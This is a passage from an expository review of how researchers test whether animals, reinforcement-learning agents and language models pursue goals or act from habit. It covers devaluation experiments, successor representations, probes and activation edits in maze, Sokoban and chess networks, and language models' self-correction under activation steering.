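In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had a 1-in-20 chance of getting a pellet each time they pressed a lever. The experimenters then made the same pellet equally likely in any second without a press. This reduced ΔP, the difference between the chance of a pellet with a press and without one, from 0.05 to zero. The pellets were as good as before, but pressing no longer brought more of them, so a goal-directed animal should stop pressing.

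Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, went further and made the action reduce the expected reward. People first learned that pressing a key earned a reward with probability 0.6 in each second, and that waiting earned nothing. In the test, waiting earned a reward with probability 0.9 in each second, so over a two-minute block someone who never pressed could expect 108 rewards, while someone who pressed every second could expect 72.

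In the first experiment, 50 participants practised one response in 24 blocks and another in 6. They pressed in about 90% of the available seconds at the end of training, and in under 40% during the test. The extra practice did not affect how far they cut back, and two further experiments also found no effect of practice.

### Does practice turn goals into habits?

These null results were surprising because, in some rat experiments, animals pass the devaluation test after moderate training but fail it after extensive training. The standard explanation is that repetition gradually strengthens a link from cue to response until the link controls the action. de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce this change in people.

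| Experiment | People | What the response achieved | Times each cue appeared in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Avoided a shock | 2 or 33 |
| 1B | 72 | Avoided a loud noise | 4, 48 or 96 |
| 2 | 43 | Earned points | 32 or 160 |
| 3A | 64 | Earned snacks | 12 or 72 |
| 3B | 51 | Earned snacks | 16 or 96 |

In the shock experiment, a square on the left or right of a screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side, which participants could cancel with a pedal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist. Participants cut their responses for that wrist by 74% and for the other by 2%, and longer training didn't reliably weaken this adjustment. In one of the snack experiments, two groups averaged 1,897 and 8,642 key presses before eating their fill of one snack. Both groups then shifted away from that snack to a similar extent.

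The two snack experiments were attempts to repeat the only study that had found the effect in people. Longer training might still produce habits, and de Wit and colleagues think that people may have formed habits but overridden them. Long training does not always produce habits in rats either. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had completed at least 100 training sessions still pressed less for alcohol if they had drunk some beforehand.

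Behaviour can also look like a habit because the devaluation failed. Other researchers had repeated the snack experiment and suggested that it produces habits within a day, so that extra training would add little. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) thought that some participants still wanted the snack. They replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost money. Most of their 107 participants then adjusted their behaviour, and the amount of training again had no effect. Those who didn't adjust were more likely to have misunderstood the instructions.

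Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the snack data as well, and found apparent habits more often where the devaluation worked less well. They also describe experiments in which people showed habits when forced to answer very quickly, and goal-directed control when they had more time. The amount of training is therefore a poor guide to what controls a response, and a response that persists after devaluation is evidence of habit only if the experimenter has checked that the outcome lost its value.

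### Planning, stored values and stored predictions

Reinforcement learning suggests mechanisms that would pass or fail these tests. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) divides reinforcement learning algorithms into two classes. Model-based algorithms use an internal model of where actions lead and what rewards follow. Model-free algorithms learn from experience how good each action is and store the result. Many researchers equate model-based learning with goal-directed action and model-free learning with habit.

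Suppose a robot at a fork can turn left toward a charger worth 10 or right toward a charger worth 1. Each turn takes it halfway down a passage, and a further step takes it to the charger. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s, and updates it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[R + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)].

Here R is the reward received, s′ is the next state, η is the learning rate and γ discounts later rewards. For simplicity, this example uses γ = 1 and η = 0.1. After training, turning left has a stored value of 10.

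If the left charger then loses its power, the first trip there lowers the value of the last step to 9 but leaves the value of turning left at 10. The second trip lowers the value of turning left to 9.9. A robot that always takes the turn with the higher stored value makes 38 trips to the dead charger before it turns right. If the experimenter instead carries it to the left charger, lets it find the power off and returns it to the fork, it still turns left, because its stored value for turning left hasn't changed. A model-based robot would work out from the same experience that turning left no longer leads to power, and would turn right immediately.

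The successor representation lies between these two methods. It stores a prediction of which states will follow, separately from the rewards in those states. Written for actions, M(s, a, s′) is the expected number of later visits to state s′ after action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The value of an action is then

Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, s′)R(s′),

where the sum runs over all states s′. For the robot at the fork, M records that turning left leads to the left charger. When the reward there changes from 10 to 0, the value of turning left also changes from 10 to 0. The robot doesn't have to simulate the route, because one multiplication and a sum are enough. *Reward Bases* makes the same point in matrix form: with M stored, recalculating values after any change in rewards is trivial.

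The stored prediction fails when the route changes instead. Suppose both chargers work, but the experimenter swaps the far halves of the passages, so that turning left now leads to the poor charger. If the robot explores the new connections from halfway down each passage but never from the fork, its prediction for the fork stays out of date.

| Change | Stored values | Successor representation | Model-based planning |
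|---|---|---|---|
| None | Left | Left | Left |
| Left charger loses its power | Left | Right | Right |
| Passages swap destinations | Left | Left | Right |

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment of this form with people. Participants saw two sequences of three images, each followed by a reward. They then saw only the later parts, with either the rewards or the final images swapped, and finally chose between the two opening images. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, Momennejad and colleagues found that people have difficulty when the transitions change, as the successor representation predicts.

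An agent can learn these predictions with the same kind of step-by-step update that Q-learning uses. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) builds a family of intermediate methods on this basis. Passing a devaluation test is therefore evidence that a system's actions depend on the outcome's value, but not that it plans. To test for planning, an experimenter has to change the route as well.

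The evidence that model-free learning is the same as habit is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies that estimated people's model-based and model-free learning from their choices in a separate task. The model-based estimate predicted how well people adjusted when an outcome was devalued, but the model-free estimate was unrelated to it.

### Momentum as resistance to change

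In behavioural momentum theory, which John Nevin developed with colleagues including Randolph Grace, momentum is something experimenters can measure. A typical experiment trains a pigeon to peck under two coloured lights, with food coming more often under one of them. The experimenter then disrupts both situations equally, for instance by feeding the pigeon beforehand. Resistance to change is high if pecking falls only a little compared with its earlier rate. A common form of the theory is

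log(B_x/B_0) = −x/r^b,

where B_0 is the rate of pecking before the disruption, B_x the rate during it, x the strength of the disruption, r the rate of food under that light and b a constant, often around 0.5. The quantity r^b plays the part of mass. If food comes four times as often under the red light as under the green, the red light has twice the mass. A disruption that reduces pecking under red to 80% of its earlier rate then reduces pecking under green to 64%.

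Nevin and colleagues found that giving pigeons extra free food under one light makes them peck less there, but also makes the pecking harder to disrupt. The free food weakens the connection between pecking and eating, as contingency degradation does. But it also increases the total food under that light, and on their theory persistence depends on that total.

A response that is highly resistant to change may still depend on its outcome, because an animal pursuing something very valuable may also be hard to disrupt. The devaluation test is more specific because it measures whether the animal gives up only the response whose outcome has lost its value.

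### How can a network learn that an outcome is worthless?

A rat can draw on its earlier experience of illness during the test. A network with fixed weights can respond to a loss of value only if its present input, or a memory of earlier inputs, contains information about the loss. The CoinRun agents had no memory and chose each action from a single image. Switching off the coin's reward after training would not have changed the images, so the agents would have behaved in the same way. Even an agent that found the coin wherever it lay would have failed such a test, so we could learn nothing from the test about how the agent chose its actions.

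The charger-seeker has the same limitation. If the experimenter cuts the charger's power, the robot still drives to the charger, because it compares positions and doesn't measure the power. Psychologists would classify this as a habit, even though the robot corrects its course after every push and follows the charger when it moves. The robot pursues the charger regardless of whether it works. Similarly, a thermostat that heats an empty house is still controlling the temperature.

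A warning light could signal that the power is off, but it might also produce a false pass. If the robot met red lights while learning to drive, it may have learned to stay still when it sees one, which is another response to a cue. The rat experiments avoid this by pairing the illness with the food and not with the lever. Similarly, the robot can learn what the lights mean in a place where it can't drive, and learn to drive with green lights only. The experimenter can then show a red light on one of two chargers and see whether the robot goes to the other. Because the other charger still works, the test also distinguishes a change of destination from a general reluctance to move.

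An experimenter might instead let the weights change while the robot learns that the outcome is worthless. That training could alter the driving policy directly, so the experiment would need a control like Adams and Dickinson's second group of rats. The control can be an identical copy of the network that goes through the same training with a different outcome.

Langosco and colleagues ran something close to a devaluation test on a trained network. Their agent moved through a maze of keys and chests. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key, while a key on its own earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were worthless.

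The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although this delayed its reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory at the top of the screen. Here the network's input did reflect the keys' loss of value, since every image showed how many keys and chests there were. But the agent had never encountered surplus keys in training. It may have been pursuing keys for their own sake, following a habit of approaching any key, or unable to compare the two numbers. To rule out the last explanation, one could first train an agent to choose correctly between a key and a chest in small mazes that sometimes contain spare keys.

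### A devaluation test for language-model agents

Schulz and Scheuber have designed a full devaluation experiment for an agent built on a language model, but they have not run it. Their interest is in compulsive behaviour, which has two competing explanations. Compulsive people may have weak goal-directed control, because they have a poor record of which response earns which outcome. Or they may have excessively strong habits, with a cue leading directly to a response. The experiment would go as follows:

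1. Train an agent by rewards to give particular responses to particular cues. Train one copy briefly and an identical copy at length.
2. Devalue one outcome. The experimenter can announce the loss of value to the agent, or can silently cut the reward to zero in a phase of its own.
3. Test both copies without feedback, and check whether they still know which response earns which outcome.
4. Silence the part of the network that connects cues directly to responses, and test again.

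If the agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, the two explanations make different predictions.

| Measurement | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of training length | Failure to adjust is similar after brief and long training | Failure to adjust appears only after long training |
| Knowledge of which response earns which outcome | Impaired | Intact |
| Silencing the cue-to-response pathway | The agent still fails to adjust | The agent adjusts again |

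Language models are harder to test this way than rats because their training text describes habits, including the claim that long practice produces them. A model might therefore show the excess-habit pattern just by continuing that text. One of two controls Schulz and Scheuber propose is a "told copy" of the model, which goes through no training but receives a written account of the training history. If the copy behaves like the trained agent, the result can't be distinguished from the effect of a description. If it behaves differently, training did something the description did not, provided the copy has shown on another task that it can use such descriptions.

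For the other control, at least two language models from other developers forecast the behavioural results. A result that they predict doesn't support either explanation. Schulz and Scheuber applied this control to an earlier experiment in which GPT-4's score on an anxiety questionnaire rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after relaxation texts. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of both changes for a human reader, so the experiment can't distinguish an anxious state from a plausible continuation of the text. The control is deliberately strict, and Schulz and Scheuber accept that it may discard genuine results.

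Silencing the pathway is the most informative step because it changes the network but leaves the text unchanged, so text continuation can't explain a change in behaviour. It is also the hardest, because it requires habit and goal-directed components that an experimenter can tell apart, and Schulz and Scheuber say that current networks rarely have them. Zhang and colleagues' robot experiments offer some hope, since the researchers blocked one of two competing routes inside π0.5 and left the other working.

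The two ways of devaluing the outcome also test different things. An agent told that an outcome is worthless may stop because the statement resembles an instruction to stop. Setting the reward to zero avoids this, but the agent then has to discover the loss, and if it keeps working for the outcome, it might only be because it hasn't discovered the loss yet. One way to check is to offer it a free choice between the two outcomes, with none of the trained cues or responses, before testing whether it still works for the worthless one.

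## What inside a network shows that an outcome is steering it?

The best internal evidence comes from editing a network's record of an outcome and watching where the network goes next. The evidence that an outcome is steering a network builds up in three steps:

1. An experimenter can read the outcome from the network's activations.
2. Changing that representation redirects the network's behaviour.
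3. The redirected network still finds a workable route from new positions.

For the first step, researchers usually train a probe, a small model that predicts one piece of information from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. When a camera image includes the charger, a probe can probably predict the charger's position from the activations even if no later part of the network uses it.

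A stored action sequence also passes the first step. The replayer on the track stores a count of the moves it has to make, so a probe trained on replayers with different counts would predict their stopping cells perfectly. The replayer passes the second step too, because changing its count from 10 to 4 makes it stop at cell 4, just as changing the remembered position does for a charger-seeker. To tell them apart, the experimenter can push each robot from cell 2 to cell 8 after its second move. The replayer makes its two remaining moves and stops at cell 10, while the charger-seeker turns round and goes to cell 4.

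### Reading the future position of a foraging agent

In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to survive in ForageWorld, a simulated 96-by-96 grid with predators and with food patches that run out and slowly refill. After each death, the agent starts again in a new random arena. The agents were recurrent networks, which carry an internal state from one step to the next. They had no explicit model of the environment and no training objective for planning, though they had to predict their position relative to the centre of the arena.

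In a new arena, the agents first explored in loops from their starting point. Later they mostly walked directly between patches they had already found, preferring those visited recently and those that yielded more food. A decoder given an agent's internal state could accurately predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider this a strong indicator of planning.

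The new arenas rule out a route stored in the network's weights, but not one that the agent learned earlier in the same life and now repeats. The decoder could easily predict such a habitual route. The internal state may also contain enough information about the agent's position and past visits to predict the destination, even if the agent never computes it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish planning from step-by-step decisions or a simple heuristic. Decoding alone has much the same problem. A stronger test would change the destination encoded in the agent's internal state and check whether the agent goes to the new one.

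### Moving the cheese inside a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind on one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. The agent had trained with the cheese in the top right part of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

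About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, high values tracked the cheese's position in the maze. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in those 11 channels with activations from other mazes, then checked the agent's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The preferred move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze. It also changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, so the channels apparently carry a little other information.

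They then set one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, at the grid point corresponding to a chosen square of the maze. The agent often went toward that square and ignored the real cheese. Since every maze has different walls, a stored sequence of moves could not have produced this behavior. The agent had to find a route through an unfamiliar maze to a destination that existed only in its activations. This is good but partial evidence for the third step.

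The control was far from complete. It worked best for squares near the path to the top right corner, and less well in larger mazes. Mini and colleagues measured it by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the route. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 with one activation edited and 0.695 with all 11 channels edited. At a constant 0.647 per step, the agent would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move or a pause only about 1% of the time, although it might still arrive after a detour. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more reliably than any edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking the cheese.

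Some edits also worked in only one direction, unlike a thermostat's dial, which can turn the temperature up or down. When the researchers subtracted the difference between the activations with and without cheese, the agent became much less likely to go for the cheese. Adding the same difference had no effect.

### Editing a plan in Sokoban

Later studies used the puzzle game Sokoban to look for whole plans as well as destinations. In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network whose activations keep the layout of the board. It runs three rounds of computation before each move, learns by trial and error, and has no built-in model of the game.

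Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained one set of probes to predict which way the agent would next push a box off each square, if it ever would. Another set predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Each probe used only the activations for that square and had 160 parameters, too few for it to solve the puzzle by itself. The probes did far better than similar probes that received the board instead of the activations. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets.

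These probes detect a plan, but a replayer contains one too, so Bush and colleagues edited the plan. They used levels designed with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They changed the activations on the short route toward "never" and those at the start of the long route toward its first move. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels in which the agent had two routes and 200 in which a box did, and compared these edits with edits of similar size in random directions.

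| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random edit | Box's route | Box's route, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits succeeded fairly often, perhaps because any strong disturbance can push the agent off the short route. But the directional edit succeeded much more often, and it specified only the first move of the long route, so the network had to produce the rest.

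In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) edited the network's plans in difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Edits to a box's direction had the intended effect 49.3% of the time on average. The rate rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. The agent tended to resist edits that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end, so some of the failures are a sign that the outcome steers the agent.

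The agent's behavior after the edits is more informative. When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent usually formed a better one and followed it. An agent replaying an edited sequence would have continued to the end of it. This result is close to the third step, although the edits changed the route and left the targets where they were. A fuller test would change the network's record of where a target is and then move the agent to a new position.

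Extra computing time also improved the agent's plans, which it would not do if the agent were following a fixed sequence of moves. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the plan that the probes read matched the agent's later behavior more closely. In the experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, six such steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In levels that the agent could solve only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't get them. The agent had also learned to gain time by walking in circles before it touched a box, and six steps of forced waiting removed about 75% of these early circles.

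Taufeeque and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of how the network makes its plans. They found 59 "path channels", most of which stand for movement in one direction. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Editing the path channels for boxes changed the agent's move as intended in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the earlier probe. Editing those for the agent's own path worked in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had partly relied on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

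The edit with the highest success rate, 99.7%, was to channels that hold the agent's next action. This edit is the least informative about the outcome because it overrides a decision the network has already made. An experimenter who looked only for the highest success rate would end up editing channels near the network's output rather than anything resembling a goal.

According to the 2025 analysis, the network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. The targets therefore help determine the plan, and the plan determines the moves. The 2024 study had tentatively concluded that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value. The 2025 analysis found competing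 routes, but the network prefers short ones only because they tend to connect first.

### A chess network that finds the right move and plays another

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for signs of planning in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They used only the network that proposes moves, without the engine's search program. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not.

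The researchers made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, and recorded the resulting activations. They then inserted these activations, one square at a time, into the network while it processed the original board. Insertions had an unusually large effect on the square where the player's following move would end. In one of the later layers, inserting activations there reduced the correct move's probability by an amount that would turn 50% into 13%. A probe also predicted that following move with 92% accuracy.

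This kind of insertion is a weaker version of the second step. It shows that the network depends on the information, but it disrupts the network's choice instead of redirecting it to one the experimenter has picked. Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead only for certain positions, and they deliberately selected puzzles in which it was likely. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider several lines of play, but that this varies greatly between positions.

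In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated the look-ahead tests on 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move is the network's first choice in an intermediate layer but not in the final output. They found similar patterns, with somewhat smaller effects. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network's estimate of its winning chances was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Most of the correct moves involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead.

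Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution. When they steered the activations away from that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The robot policy π0.5 had a similar conflict, in which the pull toward an object was usually weaker than the pull toward its old place. Finding a goal or plan inside a network, even one that affects its output, is therefore not enough to predict the network's behaviour if something else in the network can override it.

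### Reversing the direction signal

Researchers can avoid searching for a goal representation by building one into the policy. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, did this in October 2026. A goal-conditioned policy receives a target as part of its input. Theirs receives the gap between the present position and the target, measured in a space that the system learns during training. If ψ is the function that maps positions into that space, the gap is

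v = ψ(target) − ψ(present position).

The system recalculates the direction and length of v at every step and passes both to the policy. The direction in the learned space can take account of walls, whereas a straight line to the target in a maze may run through one.

In one experiment, three trained policies controlled a simulated robot in a U-shaped maze. The robot could drive forward and turn but not move sideways. Each policy was tested on 42 pairs of start and goal with four initial headings, for 504 runs in total. Reversing the direction signal, with everything else unchanged, cut success from 45.8% to 0.2%. Success also fell substantially when the signal pointed to the wrong goal or at right angles to the correct direction, or was zero. In another task, the robot had to push a puck to a target, and reversing the signal cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%. The robot still touched the puck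 often, so its movements had not simply broken down.

The policies clearly depend on the signal. But a fall in success is weaker evidence than arrival at a different target, because a robot might miss the goal either because it follows the reversed signal or because it can't handle such an unusual input. A further test on a simpler robot helps distinguish these explanations. Swaminathan and colleagues replaced the final goal with the midpoint of the shortest route to it, and the policy's chosen action stayed similar, with an average cosine of 0.789 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). When they used a point equally far away but off the route, the cosine was −0.072. The action therefore changes sensibly with the target. These results don't show whether a network would form such a signal if nobody supplied it.

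### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines behavioural tests with probes. The agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B, moved through grids that ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells and from open spaces to dense mazes. Before each move, it received the whole grid as text, reasoned briefly and chose up, down, left or right. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest, and from 100% in open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

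The researchers then reflected, rotated or transposed the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to success or accuracy. This is some evidence against dependence on particular layouts, but the comparison may not detect a simple preference for one direction. If the original grids faced in random directions, a preference for going right would help in some and hurt in others, and the effects could cancel out.

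Another test added a key to the grid. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the agent collected it and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its non-optimal moves in these grids, 75% went toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one passed a useless key, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

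The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. But the prompt also explained that the agent needs a key to open a door, which may have drawn the agent toward keys even when there was no door. Either way, a cue competed with the stated goal but rarely stopped the agent from reaching that goal.

To find out what the model represented, the researchers trained probes to predict the contents of each cell from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. A nonlinear probe was right for about 70% of cells. In 11 by 11 grids, it was right for 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The resulting map was blurred, often marking several neighbouring cells as the agent or the goal, and it showed walls poorly. But the most likely positions of the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two cells from the true ones, even in the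 largest grids. The map's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after the model had reasoned.

If the agent acts on an inaccurate internal map, some of its mistakes should be good moves on that map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. Across all moves, however, 86.9% were optimal in the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded map. The researchers attribute the gap to reducing each blurred position to a single cell. When they allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, more of the moves were optimal on the decoded maps than in the real grid. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because allowing more positions makes more moves count as optimal.

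They also trained decoders to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. With activations recorded after reasoning, the best decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning. Longer plans were easier to decode before reasoning than after, with the first five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed in only 0.1% of cases, but that is a weak baseline because moves in a grid often repeat, so a decoder that had learned only what typical routes look like would also beat it.

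All of this evidence is correlational, and the study's attempt to establish causation mostly failed. The researchers moved the agent or the goal in a 7-by-7 grid so that the best move changed, then inserted activations from one version of the grid into the other. Replacing activations in one layer at a time never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers at once did, but only at the text describing the grid or immediately before the answer, which is close to giving the model a different grid or a different answer. The map and the plans therefore meet the first step, with some reservations about the baselines, but we don't know whether the model uses the representations that the probes read.

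### When no goal representation turns up

GPT-OSS-20B moved almost perfectly in small grids, so the failure of the single-layer edits doesn't show that it wasn't pursuing the goal. A network may spread its representation of a goal across layers or contain several copies of it. Mini and colleagues' 11 channels were only part of what drew the maze agent to the cheese, so disabling them might have little effect. The choice of probe also matters, since a linear probe alone would have missed much of the language model's map.

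A system can also pursue an outcome without representing it in its activations. The controller on the track that always heads for cell 10 needs only the rule "go right below 10 and left above 10", which a network could store in its weights. Because the outcome is the same in every run, a probe has no differences to learn from. The controller is still pursuing cell 10, although it would not meet Okasha's requirement of an inner state that represents the end state.

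So the objection is right that the absence of a readable goal is weak evidence against goal pursuit, but the objection isn't evidence for goal pursuit. Someone who believes a network has a goal too scattered to find must rely on behavioural tests, which can't always distinguish a different goal from a false belief.

When the activations reveal nothing, researchers can also edit the weights. Changing the 10 in the controller's rule to a 4 would make the controller head for cell 4 from either side. In a large network, it is hard to know which weights to change, but the Sokoban work suggests that this is sometimes possible. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend routes, and the agent, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, solved a 40-by-40 level.

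## Do language models return to the task after being pushed off it?

Language models sometimes return to the task after a disturbance, but it is often hard to tell whether the task or the surrounding text brought them back. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from its context, which contains the question and everything it has written so far. The program that runs the model picks a token, adds it to the context and repeats the step. This always creates a loop, because each token becomes input for the next.

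Each word a language model writes becomes part of its input, and this loop can reinforce a drift as easily as correct it. A thermostat opposes a change in temperature, but language models first learn to produce likely continuations of text. If a model is asked about tax and writes three sentences about gardening, the most likely continuation is usually another sentence about gardening.

As long as the recent text is on topic, a model that continues it will write much the same answer as a model that tracks the task. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to make the recent text conflict with the question. Even then, a model that gets back on topic may not be tracking the task. If one stray sentence follows a page of relevant reasoning, the model could do so just by continuing that reasoning.

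### When the loop reinforces errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tests models on a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. Each turn gives the model one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model updates its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an early mistake doesn't automatically make later turns count as wrong.

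If every turn had the same independent chance p of being correct, the chance of completing n turns without a mistake would be pⁿ. With p = 0.99, this falls below one half after 69 turns. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this part of the study, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below one half within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the task went on.

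The growing context could explain the decline, so Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. When the history was entirely correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and it affected larger models too. It is the opposite of course correction, because each mistake makes the next one more likely.

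Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models favor success over continuing the context. But the models' reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers, and removing the history helped the other models too. So the reasoning models may have avoided the drift by ignoring their previous output, just as sensor noise did not affect the walking oscillators because they had no sensors.

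Irrelevant text can also make a model lose its place in a task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) examines a counter that a model writes down and reads back at every step. Inserting blocks of text into the context damaged the counter far more than it did the model's processing of the current item.

### Steering a model off its subject

An experimenter can also push a model off topic by disturbing its activations. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, 2026) asked five models to explain how to do things such as organise a closet or calculate a probability. While each model answered, they steered it toward an unrelated subject by adding a fixed direction to its activations at every word.

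The researchers took the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into many features, each ideally standing for one concept. For each feature, they chose a strength at which the model's first attempt at an answer would score about 30 out of 100. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each response into attempts wherever the tested model openly started again, for instance with "wait, that's not right", and scored them.

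In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain probability while steering pushed it toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying down, then said it had made a mistake and started again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75. The correction was incomplete, because the second attempt still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses. It did not restart in any of 7,892 trials without steering. The table also includes the model's results in two other experiments.

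| Condition | Restarted | Restarted and improved |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Steering, with 26 features disabled | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Steering, with an instruction to self-monitor | 31.7% | 14.8% |

The other four models, all smaller, restarted and improved in fewer than 1% of responses. Llama-3.3-70B also differs from them in training, and from some of them in design, so the comparison can't show that size is the cause. Directions derived from Wikipedia articles produced a similar rate of 3.6%, so the result doesn't depend on the sparse autoencoder.

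These percentages count only restarts that the model announced, so 3.8% excludes any cases where a model drifted back to the question without saying so. The rate also depends on the strength of the steering. Restarts were most common slightly below the chosen strength, and stronger steering often produced repetitive text.

### What triggers the restart?

A model might restart because it detects the interference with its activations, or because its own text is off topic. To tell these explanations apart, McKenzie and colleagues copied the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered responses in which the model had corrected itself. They then gave this text to the same model, without steering, as the opening of its own answer.

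In a matched comparison, the unsteered model corrected itself in 7.0–13.5% of cases and the steered model in 2–3%. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% of the steered model's. The text alone can therefore trigger a correction, and steering makes corrections rarer and less successful.

This is consistent with course correction, since a feedback system should respond to the disturbed quantity, which here is the text. But a restart might still be a habit triggered by any passage that reads oddly. One could test this by keeping the off-topic opening and changing the question to one that the opening answers. A model that compares its text with the question should then continue, while a model with the habit should still restart.

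A second control tests whether continuing the first few relevant sentences after the restart is enough to keep the model on topic. In 447 episodes of successful self-correction, McKenzie and colleagues compared the text after the restart with two other continuations, all under steering. They used a simpler scoring method, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Text produced under steering | Average score |
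|---|---|
| Continuation with no opening supplied | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an on-topic opening of matched length | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic opening raised the score by about 22 points, and the model's own correction raised it by about 46. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for only about half of the improvement. The rest could come from the wording of the correction, which may guide the model better than a generic opening does, or from internal processes that the correction triggers.

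The comparison may exaggerate the remaining half, because an episode entered the sample only if the later attempt scored higher than the first, while the continuations of the matched openings were not selected this way. A fairer test would keep each response up to the restart, generate several new continuations from that point, and score all of them.

### Disabling, prompting and training the correction

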